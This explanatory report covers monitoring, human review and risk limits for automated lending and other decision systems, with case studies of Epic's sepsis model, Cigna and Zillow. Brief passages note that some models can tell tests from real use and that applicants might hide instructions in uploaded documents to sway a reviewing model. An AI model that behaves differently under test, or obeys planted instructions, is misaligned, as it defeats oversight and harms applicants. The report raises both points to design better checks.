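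A small number of human checks can correct an estimate based on many automatic ones. Suppose a second model predicts that reviewers would reverse 4.0% of the lender's 50,000 decisions. In a random sample of 500, it predicts 4.4%, but reviewers reverse 3.0%, so it overestimates by 1.4 points. Subtracting this from 4.0% gives a corrected figure of 2.6% for the whole day. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a general version of this method. In a test on US census data, the method needed 177 checked cases to establish a link between age and income, while the standard approach needed 282.

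The checked cases have to be representative of the unchecked ones. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines the two in a different way and likewise tested its method on cases from the same population. If the lender's reviewers see only disputed refusals, the correction will reflect those refusals and may be wrong for everyone else.

### Accuracy within groups

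A good average can hide a group for which the model fails. Suppose 10,000 of the lender's loans have reached the end of their first year:

| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 15 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 285 | 280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 310 |

The total commonly varies by 17 either way by chance, so 310 looks fine. But the number of defaults among self-employed borrowers commonly varies by only about four, and they defaulted twice as often as predicted. The lender is losing money on these borrowers, and some of them have taken on debt they can't repay.

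The lender should compare groups defined by where faults can arise, such as application source, bank, region, loan type and model version, as well as by personal characteristics. The broken feed affected customers of one bank, and comparisons by age or sex would not have separated them from other applicants. Compliance officers should judge separately whether a difference between groups is lawful.

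Results for small groups are unreliable. If the model predicts 1.5 defaults among 50 borrowers and three occur, the rate is double the prediction, but that would often happen by chance. The lender can pool several months of data, but it will then take longer to detect a real problem. Checking 100 groups also brings back the problem of multiple tests. Naveed and colleagues found that subgroup checks get less attention than simple limits or measures of drift.

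### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented case, a model used in hospitals performed poorly and most of its users didn't notice. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

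The software ran as designed and produced a new score every 15 minutes. Drift checks probably wouldn't have helped, because the model may have been this weak from its first day at the hospital. The missing check was a comparison of the scores with patient outcomes at that hospital.

Much of the gap between the two figures came from how sepsis was defined, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. A lender would make a similar mistake if it counted every refusal that nobody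 overturned as correct.

Other checks of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reviewed several of Epic's models and found that they generally performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

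Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites.

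The new version still raised many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had the condition. The score needed to reach that 60% varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or too few. At Emory Healthcare, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers judged each visit as a whole, but 0.76 when they judged every individual score.

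These results may make the model look slightly better than it is, because its alerts can prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. However, Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals adopted the model. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

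### Generative models and agents

The lender's drafting model produces text, so data scientists can't check its output against default rates as they would a score. They can still chart simple measures such as length, cost, response time and how often the model declines a request. Sudden changes are worth investigating, but these measures can miss errors such as an invented figure, which may not change a report's length.

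To measure quality, teams commonly have another language model grade a sample. The lender could ask the grader a narrow question, such as whether every figure in a draft appears in its source documents. Suppose that, in tests on drafts people have already checked, the grader flags 90% of those with an invented figure and 5% of the others. If it then flags 6.7% of a new sample, the share of drafts with an invented figure is about (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged drafts therefore contain no invented figure.

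Sample size matters as well. If the true rate rose from 2% to 5%, the flagged share would rise from 6.7% to about 9.3%. In a daily sample of 200 drafts, that means about 19 flags instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a week, it means about 130 instead of 94, which probably isn't chance. The grader can also drift, so the lender should regularly rerun it on the drafts that people marked.

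Some systems look up documents before they write an answer. Naveed and colleagues advise grading the search separately from the writing, because otherwise data scientists can't tell from a wrong answer whether the system failed to find the right document or found it but didn't use it.

For an agent, the main measure is task success, which the lender should judge by the task's effects. A refund succeeds if the payment system confirms that the correct amount reached the account on file. The lender should also chart the steps per refund, failed tool calls and repeated actions. Naveed and colleagues note that a satisfactory final response can conceal loops, unnecessary tool calls and half-finished work. If the typical refund goes from seven steps to twelve while the success rate holds steady, something has changed, and the agent may be close to failing.

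There is little evidence that tools sold to detect when a system has got worse actually work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 approaches and tools and found that 45 had no formal evaluation, which was especially common for generative AI. One supplier says it has monitored more than 10 billion outputs, but that figure measures how much customers use the product, not how many faults it catches.

A supplier can also replace the model behind a service without changing its name. The lender should ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one. The lender can also run the same 200 tasks with known answers every day, much as it does to check a bought fraud score. Because the model's answers vary, it should count successes instead of looking for changed outputs. If the model normally completes 190 of the tasks and chance moves that number by about three, a control chart would flag any day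 below 181.

An update can improve most answers and still break something. A new version might write clearer letters but start giving amounts as "1.250,00", which the lender's payment software reads as $1.25. The daily tasks should pass through the same software as real work. They should also look like ordinary requests, since some models can distinguish tests from real use. The lender can adapt the tasks from old requests after removing personal details.

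## How human reviewers sample and correct decisions

The data scientists' charts can show that approvals have fallen, but not whether the lender should have approved a particular applicant. A reviewer with the full file can usually work that out in about six minutes. The lender can't afford the 625 reviewers it would need to check every decision, so it has to choose which files to review.

### Choosing the files

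| How the lender picks files | What this is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Estimating the overall error rate; noticing faults nobody expected | Most individual mistakes |
| High stakes, such as the largest loans | Preventing the most expensive mistakes | Faults among small loans |
| Low model confidence, such as scores near the 6% threshold | Finding many mistakes per hour | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
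| Appeals and complaints | Helping people who object | People who don't object, and loans approved by mistake |

Only the random sample shows how often the system is wrong overall. Every decision is equally likely to be selected, so on average the share of wrong decisions in the sample matches the share among all 50,000. The other methods over-represent some kinds of case. Suppose 700 of a day's 1,000 wrong decisions concern the 10,000 applicants whose scores are closest to the threshold. Reviewers who read 400 of those applicants' files will find about 28 mistakes, or 7%. A manager who applied that rate to the whole day would expect 3,500 wrong decisions, more than three times the real number.

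A sample of borderline cases would also have missed the broken credit bureau feed almost entirely, because applicants with blank histories scored well above the threshold.

The lender can mix methods by drawing at random from each group at a different rate. If reviewers read 300 of the 10,000 borderline files and find 7% wrong, and read 100 of the other 40,000 and find 1% wrong, the overall estimate is 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.2%. This works because the lender knows each file's chance of selection. It doesn't work for appeals, because applicants decide whether to appeal. Sampling this way also leaves only 100 files to cover most of the day's decisions, and those would contain about four cases from the broken feed, compared with 12 in a simple random sample of 400.

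The simplest plan is to keep the random sample separate from cases selected for specific reasons. At the lender, five reviewers read 400 random files a day, and four more read 200 complaints, the 60 largest loans and the 60 scores nearest the threshold. The lender counts the two sets of results separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends matching oversight to the stakes. A person should approve individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, because case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping at high volume.

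Software should draw the random sample. If reviewers can skip long files or those with missing documents, the sample is no longer random.

### When to raise the alarm

With 2% of decisions wrong, the five reviewers expect eight mistakes in their 400 files. They raise an alarm at 16 or more. The binomial formula gives the chance of any particular count:

*chance of exactly k wrong in n files = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)*

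Here p is the share of all decisions that are wrong, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k files out of n. Adding up the chances for 16 and above gives the first row of this table. The other rows show what happens if the lender halves the sample:

| Files a day | Alarm at | False alarms, with 2% wrong | Caught on the first day, with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 0.8% of days | 85% |
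| 200 | 8 | 5% of days | 79% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.8% of days | 55% |

If the lender halves the alarm level along with the sample, false alarms rise from about three to 18 a year. Setting the level at 10 keeps false alarms rare, but the first day's sample then catches the fault only 55% of the time. The alarm comes after 1.8 days on average instead of 1.2, so the lender makes about 1,000 more wrong refusals each time a feed breaks. In return, it saves the work of two and a half reviewers.

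The number of files reviewed matters much more than the share of decisions they represent. A sample of 400 would work about as well for a lender making 500,000 decisions a day, and a lender making 5,000 a day would need nearly as many files.

Smaller faults take longer to find. If the error rate rises only to 3%, the daily alarm goes off on about 15% of days, so the lender waits about a week on average. A weekly total helps. With an alarm at 75 mistakes in 2,800 files, the lender would catch 85% of weeks in which 3% of decisions were wrong, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of normal weeks.

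Reviewers should also record the cause of each mistake. During the broken feed, about 12 of the 20 mistakes in a day's sample would involve a blank credit history. If the lender tracks eight causes that each account for about one mistake on a normal day, an alarm that goes off at six mistakes with the same cause would catch this fault on the first day about 98% of the time.

### Do reviewers notice the mistakes?

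All of these figures hold only if reviewers recognise every wrong decision. If they catch only 60%, an error rate of 5% looks like 3%, and the daily alarm goes off on 15% of days instead of 85%, a much larger drop than halving the sample would cause.

One reason reviewers might miss mistakes is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right,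 but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a task closer to reading loan files. Each worker compared ten greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, with the tables in company reports. The researchers scored seven of the ten figures and had planted errors in four of those. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The lender's reviewers might spot a mistyped salary more easily than a misapplied lending rule.

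Half the workers had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure. They missed more errors than the other half, and the International AI Safety Report cites this as evidence that extra effort discourages correction. But they rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference. Workers with a more negative view of AI caught more errors.

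*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it, while studies of experts doing their normal work found a much weaker effect or none. This suggests that trained loan reviewers would do better than online workers, though the radiologists were experts too.

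*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent. But participants under time pressure relied more heavily on the advice, which seemed to make their mistakes worse. The researchers note that their simulated time pressure may have affected the result.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer to the system more when its answer is harder to check. The lender would probably gain more from putting the payslip next to the income field than from explaining the score.

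In these experiments, almost a third of the later mammogram suggestions and more than half of the scored emissions figures were wrong, compared with one loan decision in 50 at the lender. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The lender's reviewers, who encounter errors far less often, may therefore miss more than the participants did.

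### Cigna's claim reviews

A person can sign every decision without really reviewing any. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Spending six minutes on each claim would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time for those two months.

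Cigna reviews claims with a process it calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. It estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

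Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its public response, Cigna writes that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated code, and the process involves no algorithms or AI. None of this shows how carefully its doctors examined the claims they denied, and software can do a great deal of harm without AI, as Michigan's fraud software did.

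Appeals can't show how many of the denials were wrong. A congressional letter quoted by ProPublica cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different kind of denial, in which an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance. The letter suggested that PxDx might also be leaving patients with bills their insurance should cover. Reviewing a random sample of the 300,000 claims alongside the patients' files would provide much better evidence.

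Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 the judge removed three of the six plaintiffs because they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied breaking the law.

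Two named plaintiffs remained when both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on August 24, 2026. It proposes that the plaintiffs ask by October 29 to represent other patients, and that the two sides exchange arguments on that request until March 2027. The court's schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

### Green's objection to required oversight

Many policies respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm because someone will supposedly catch its mistakes, then blame that person for the ones that get through. Green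 would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

Green made a similar point to the *Financial Times* in 2025, saying that overseers often have little time and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's process fits the argument well, because a doctor's signature made the software's denials look like medical judgements.

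In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can plan for that, as democracies do with officials. Laux's principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve, and having several people decide together. Laux also distinguishes people who influence a decision as it is made from those who check it afterwards, because the two groups need different safeguards.

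*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for oversight to work: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Gaube and colleagues turn similar conditions into a template for planning oversight. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They tried the template on four kinds of work but did not measure whether it helped people catch more errors. They acknowledge that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

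Green is right that an organisation relying on human review should have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. The replies suggest ways to improve review but offer little evidence of how much these help. Green's objection applies less to the lender's random sample, since the lender uses it to measure the system and doesn't treat each decision as safe because a person might have checked it. The measurement will still be wrong if the reviewers miss mistakes.

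### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Organisations often use the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that people change, as evidence of oversight. Green warns that such counts can mislead. Here are three groups of 1,000 reviewed files with the same override rate:

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions reversed by mistake | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
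| Good system, attentive reviewers | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Faulty system, inattentive reviewers | 60 | 12 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Good system, confused reviewers | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1.2% |

A target for overrides would make this worse, since reviewers could meet it by reversing sound decisions. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If overrides halve in the week after the lender raises the daily review quota, the reviewers have probably started to rush. To interpret the rate, the lender needs a separate measure of how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

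### Testing the reviewers

The lender can get that measure by planting test cases, which are files with decisions it already knows are wrong. Airport security does the same when software adds images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. The lender might take an old application, change the income field to contradict the payslip, and add the file to a reviewer's queue. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which files they are. The cases should include misapplied rules as well as typing errors, because people find the two at very different rates.

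With two test cases per reviewer per day, the lender has 200 results after 20 working days. If reviewers catch 120, their catch rate is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. An override rate of 1.2% then suggests that about 2% of decisions are wrong, assuming that reviewers rarely reverse correct ones. The lender could also lower its alarm threshold from 16 mistakes to 11. That would raise the chance of catching the broken feed on the first day from 15% to about 65%, with false alarms on about 1% of days. The lender must leave the test cases out of the daily count, or they could set off the alarm.

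In a blind second reading, another reviewer decides a real application without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's conclusion. This matters because people who have all seen the same suggestion may agree and still be wrong, as Beck and colleagues point out. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public gave their own answers before seeing an AI's advice, and automation bias occurred in no more than 9% of cases in either group. The task was very different from reading mammograms, so the low figure doesn't prove that answering first reduced the bias.

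Suppose reviewers reread 40 of the 400 random files each day. After 50 days, the first readers have found 24 wrong decisions in those 2,000 files and the second readers have found 30, including 18 that the first readers also found. The first readers therefore caught 60% of the errors the second readers found. The method the lender used to estimate how many systems its inventory had missed gives a total of about 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 wrong decisions. The true number is probably higher, because both readers tend to miss the hardest cases. If a blind reading takes 12 minutes, rereading 40 files a day would require one more full-time reviewer.

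When two careful reviewers reach different conclusions about the same self-employed applicant, the lending policy may be too vague to give a clear answer. A senior reviewer should settle the case and clarify the rule.

The lender also needs to limit each reviewer's workload. Eighty files a day leave no time for breaks. At 60 files a day, the lender would need seven reviewers for the same sample. If it can't pay for them, it should reduce the sample rather than have reviewers read faster. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. The lender should record reading times, because an average of a few seconds clearly signals a problem. But a normal reading time doesn't prove that a reviewer paid attention. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent about as long on the figures they judged wrongly as on those they judged correctly.

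### AI models as first reviewers

An AI model could read every file first and pass the suspicious ones to people. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, but the lender can use its own random sample to test a particular model.

Suppose that over 25 days, reviewers read 10,000 random files and reverse 200 decisions. A language model reads the same files and flags 140 of those 200, along with 490 of the other 9,800. It agrees with the reviewers on 94.5% of the files, but a program that never flagged anything would agree on 98%. The lender learns more from the share of wrong decisions the model finds (70%) and the share of its flags that are right (22%).

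Such a model could still be useful. It would flag about 3,150 of the 50,000 daily decisions, few enough for 40 reviewers to check. If they recognised every mistake, they would correct about 700 decisions a day, compared with 64 if they read 3,200 files chosen at random. If a reviewer costs $300 a day and the model costs five cents a file, each corrected decision would cost about $21 with the model and $188 without it.

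The main danger is that the model will make the same errors as the loan system. If it is given only the decision record, it uses the same blank credit history and rates the refusal as reasonable. During the broken feed, it would therefore flag the 1,500 extra wrong refusals at the same 5% rate as correct decisions. The daily number of flags would stay at about 3,150, and the lender would see no sign of the fault. Attentive people reviewing a random sample with the full file would find about 20 mistakes instead of eight.

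The model would be more independent if it were given evidence that the loan system didn't use, such as payslips and bank statements. Using a different supplier's model may help less, since models trained on similar material can make similar mistakes. The lender can check this with planted cases that imitate past faults, including the blank histories and the misread salaries. It should also test whether applicants can influence the model by hiding instructions in the documents they upload.

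People may also defer to the reviewing model, as they do to the original system. The five reviewers should therefore keep drawing their 400 files from all 50,000 decisions, including those the model passed, and should record their own judgment on each file before seeing the model's result.

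## How risk managers measure exposure and set limits

Reviewers can tell the invented lender that 5% of its decisions are now wrong, up from 2%. A risk manager has to work out what that costs and how long the lender can let the errors continue.

### From an error rate to a deadline

To calculate exposure, risk managers need to know the cost of each extra wrong decision. In the broken credit bureau feed, the extra mistakes are refusals of people the lender would normally approve. About 3% of approved borrowers default, so a loan earns 600 − 10,000 × 0.03 = $300 on average. Suppose half of the wrongly refused people accept a loan when the lender writes to them later. The lender then loses an average of $150 per wrongly refused person, plus $50 for reopening the file, so each wrong refusal costs $200.

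At 1,500 extra wrong refusals a day, the fault costs $300,000 a day. If the lender will tolerate a loss of $1 million per incident, it has about three and a third days:

*days until the fault must stop = tolerable loss ÷ (extra wrong decisions per day × cost of each)*

Other faults leave more or less time:

| Fault | Extra wrong decisions a day | Cost of each | Loss a day | Time to reach $1 million |
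|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken credit bureau feed | 1,500 | $200 | $300,000 | 80 hours |
| Model approves people with a 10% chance of default | 1,500 | $400 | $600,000 | 40 hours |
| Comparison site's misread salaries | 4,500 | $200 | $900,000 | 27 hours |
| Refund agent reads cents as dollars | 400 | $24,750 | $9.9 million | 2.4 hours |

The time runs from the start of the fault, which may be days before anyone notices it. The loss is also uncertain when it is estimated from a sample. If reviewers find 20 mistakes in 400 files, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%, so the fault could cost between $100,000 and $500,000 a day. A cautious risk manager would plan for the higher figure, which leaves two days.

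### A warning level and a hard limit

A risk indicator is a measure that warns of loss or harm and has a set limit. One useful indicator is the estimated loss since a fault began. A lender that wants to keep this loss under $1 million has to act before the estimate reaches that amount, because the loss keeps growing while people respond.

Suppose it takes eight hours to get permission to suspend lending and switch the system off. The broken feed costs another $100,000 in that time, so the hard limit should be $900,000. When losses reach that limit, the lender orders the system stopped even if nobody has found the cause. If finding and repairing a fault usually takes a day and a half, which costs $450,000, the warning level should be that far below the hard limit, at $450,000. The warning then comes after 36 hours, the order to stop after 72, and the stop itself after 80.

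Those amounts are too high for a faster fault. The comparison-site error costs $300,000 in the eight hours it takes to stop lending, so a hard limit of $900,000 would let the loss reach $1.2 million. A better rule is to order a stop as soon as

*loss so far + (loss per day × days needed to stop) ≥ tolerable loss*

For the comparison-site error, that means stopping at $700,000, about 19 hours after it starts. The refund agent would lose $3.3 million in eight hours, so no warning to a person could arrive in time, and the agent needs an automatic cap. It normally pays out $100,000 a day, so the software could block all further payments once the day's total reaches $200,000. The fault would reach that cap after eight payments.

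Small faults need a limit too. A 0.2 percentage point rise in the error rate costs $20,000 a day, so losses would take 50 days to reach $1 million. The lender could also limit its total losses from faults over a year. Nobody whose bonus depends on lending volume should be able to raise any of these limits during an incident.

In the OCC's framework for examiners, thresholds and escalation may depend on a system's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. Morrison Foerster also reports that banks should not have to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they will accept) for AI. That seems sensible for financial losses, since a mistaken refund costs the lender the same whether software or a clerk sent it.

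### Severe errors that averages hide

Suppose a fraudster borrows $10,000 in someone else's name. The lender writes off the loan and spends another $10,000 on legal costs and compensation. Ten such loans a day cost as much as the 1,000 ordinary wrong decisions at $200 each, but they raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.02%. A daily random sample of 400 files would include one of these loans about every 12 days.

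If a random sample of n decisions contains no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of all decisions are severe errors, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 400, the upper limit is 0.75%, or 375 severe errors a day in a system that makes 50,000 decisions a day.

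If reviewers find no severe errors in 25 days, or 10,000 files, the upper limit on the severe error rate falls to 0.03%, or 15 errors a day. To rule out more than one a day, the lender would need 150,000 clean files, which would take over a year at 400 files a day. If reviewers catch only 60% of severe errors, the upper limit after a clean sample of 400 is 1.25%, or 625 errors a day.

**Targeted searches** are a faster way to find severe errors. Suppose eight of the ten fraudulent loans went to applicants whose phone number had changed in the previous week, and 250 of the day's approved loans fit that description. Three reviewers could read nearly all of those files in a day and find most of the eight. But a search only finds errors that fit a pattern somebody has thought of, so the lender still needs its random sample.

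**Near misses** are errors that a person or a control caught before they did harm. Suppose the refund agent's $1,000 limit normally blocks two payments a month, and this month it blocks 12. The lender lost nothing on those payments, so a loss report wouldn't include them. But the agent may be multiplying some refunds by 100, and an $8 refund would then go out as $800, under the limit. The lender should investigate blocked payments as failures of the agent, even though the limit worked.

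**Stress tests** check how a system would perform under conditions it hasn't yet faced. The lender could rerun last month's applications with one bank's histories blanked out, or with every salary divided by twelve, and count how many decisions change. It could also recalculate its profits assuming more defaults. If a recession raised the average default rate to 8%, the lender would lose an average of $200 per loan, or $6 million a day on 30,000 loans. It doesn't learn about missed first payments for a month, and by then it would have made loans that will lose about $180 million. Any alarm based on outcomes would come too late to keep losses within the $1 million tolerance, so the lender has to limit its exposure in advance, for example by lending less when unemployment rises.

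**Scenario analysis** covers events that the lender can't simulate with old data. People from several roles describe a plausible chain of events and ask what they would see first, who would act, and what the loss might be. For example, the credit bureau might go offline for three days while the lender's only fallback handles 4,000 applications a day. The estimates are partly guesses, but the participants may discover that two departments are relying on the same 50 loan officers.

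### Zillow Offers: a loss that sales figures hid

Zillow, a US property website, publishes automated estimates of home values. In 2018 it started buying homes to renovate and resell, a business it called Zillow Offers. Like the lender, it learned only months later whether a purchase had been a good decision.

Between July and September 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public. On October 18 it stopped signing contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, citing limits on its capacity to renovate and process them. On November 2 it announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, and predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses. The later losses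 were smaller than predicted. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a total write-down of $407.9 million, and a loss before tax of $881 million for the division that contained Zillow Offers.

The division's quarterly sales results showed the problem late. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the homes and services sold, was about $60 million in the first quarter and $70 million in the second, but in the third it made a gross loss of $237 million. Without the $304 million write-down, it would have made a gross profit of about $67 million that quarter, because Zillow was still selling homes for more than they had cost even as it overpaid for new ones. The gross profits in the first half of the year didn't cover selling costs, interest and overheads, and the division lost $118 million before tax in that period.

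The growing stock of unsold homes was a more timely warning sign. In early November, Zillow held about 9,800 homes, had contracts to buy another 8,200, and expected to lose 5% to 7% on them (Fortune, 2021). At the year's average selling price of $387,600, the 18,000 homes were worth about $7 billion, so every percentage point of error in the price forecasts could cost about $70 million. A risk manager could have measured this exposure before any of the homes sold by multiplying the number of unsold homes by a plausible forecasting error per home, and then set a limit on the result. The public figures don't include the limits Zillow had set internally.

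Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. But the pricing model did not set the number of homes to buy, and Zillow's managers had reason to want many. Barton told investors that the business "only becomes consistently profitable at scale", according to another article in Fortune (2021).

Investors who sued the company allege that managers also changed the prices. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes the allegations. It let the investors sue as a group but did not decide whether their account was true. They say Zillow fell behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Managers allegedly added up to 7% to the algorithm's price, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors'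 pay and the scope of their work, and that many contractors then took on less work, which left homes waiting for renovation and exposed to falling prices for longer.

If the allegations are true, people caused some of the overpayments. In the first half of 2021, the division's gross profit was about 9% of revenue, so an extra 7% on the purchase price would have used up most of it. Nobody can work out from the published accounts how much of the $407.9 million came from the model, the additions or the delays. Recording the model's price separately from the final offer would make this easier. Suppose a model prices a home at $380,000, managers raise the offer to $399,000, and the home brings in $370,000 after costs. The company loses $29,000, but replacing the model would fix only the $10,000 that comes from its price, because the other $19,000 comes from the managers' addition.

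The lawsuit continues, and the trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

### Faults that several systems share

The lender's own systems can fail together. Suppose the broken credit bureau feed also causes the lender to set credit limits too low and phone the wrong late payers. The lender loses $300,000 a day through the loan system, $120,000 through credit limits and $80,000 through collections. Each team compares its own loss with the $1 million tolerance and thinks the lender has at least three days before reaching that limit. But the losses total $500,000 a day, so the lender will reach it in two days. Risk managers can use the inventory to see which losses to add together.

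The Federal Reserve calls this aggregate model risk, which arises when models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. Language models add another shared dependency. If the lender's drafting model, its refund agent and the model that reviews its loan files all use the same base model, an update from the supplier could affect all three overnight.

Systems can also affect one another while each works as designed. Suppose a customer owes $2,000 on a $5,000 credit line, so she is using 40% of it. One system cuts her limit to $2,500, and she is now using 80%. A second system raises her risk score because she is using so much of her credit, and the first then cuts her limit again. She hasn't borrowed more or missed a payment. Both systems' records look correct, so the lender would have to track customers across systems to notice the problem. It could count customers whose limits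 have fallen twice in three months although their debts haven't grown.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent shared faults. Suppose a loan model and a reviewing model each get 5% of cases wrong. Both will be wrong on about 125 of the 50,000 daily decisions if their errors are independent, but on about 2,500 if they always fail on the same cases.

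Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent models' errors are, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with independent errors would agree more than 33% of the time. Still, two of the best models may be worse at checking each other than their separate accuracy suggests.

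*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models share misconceptions, because the study measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

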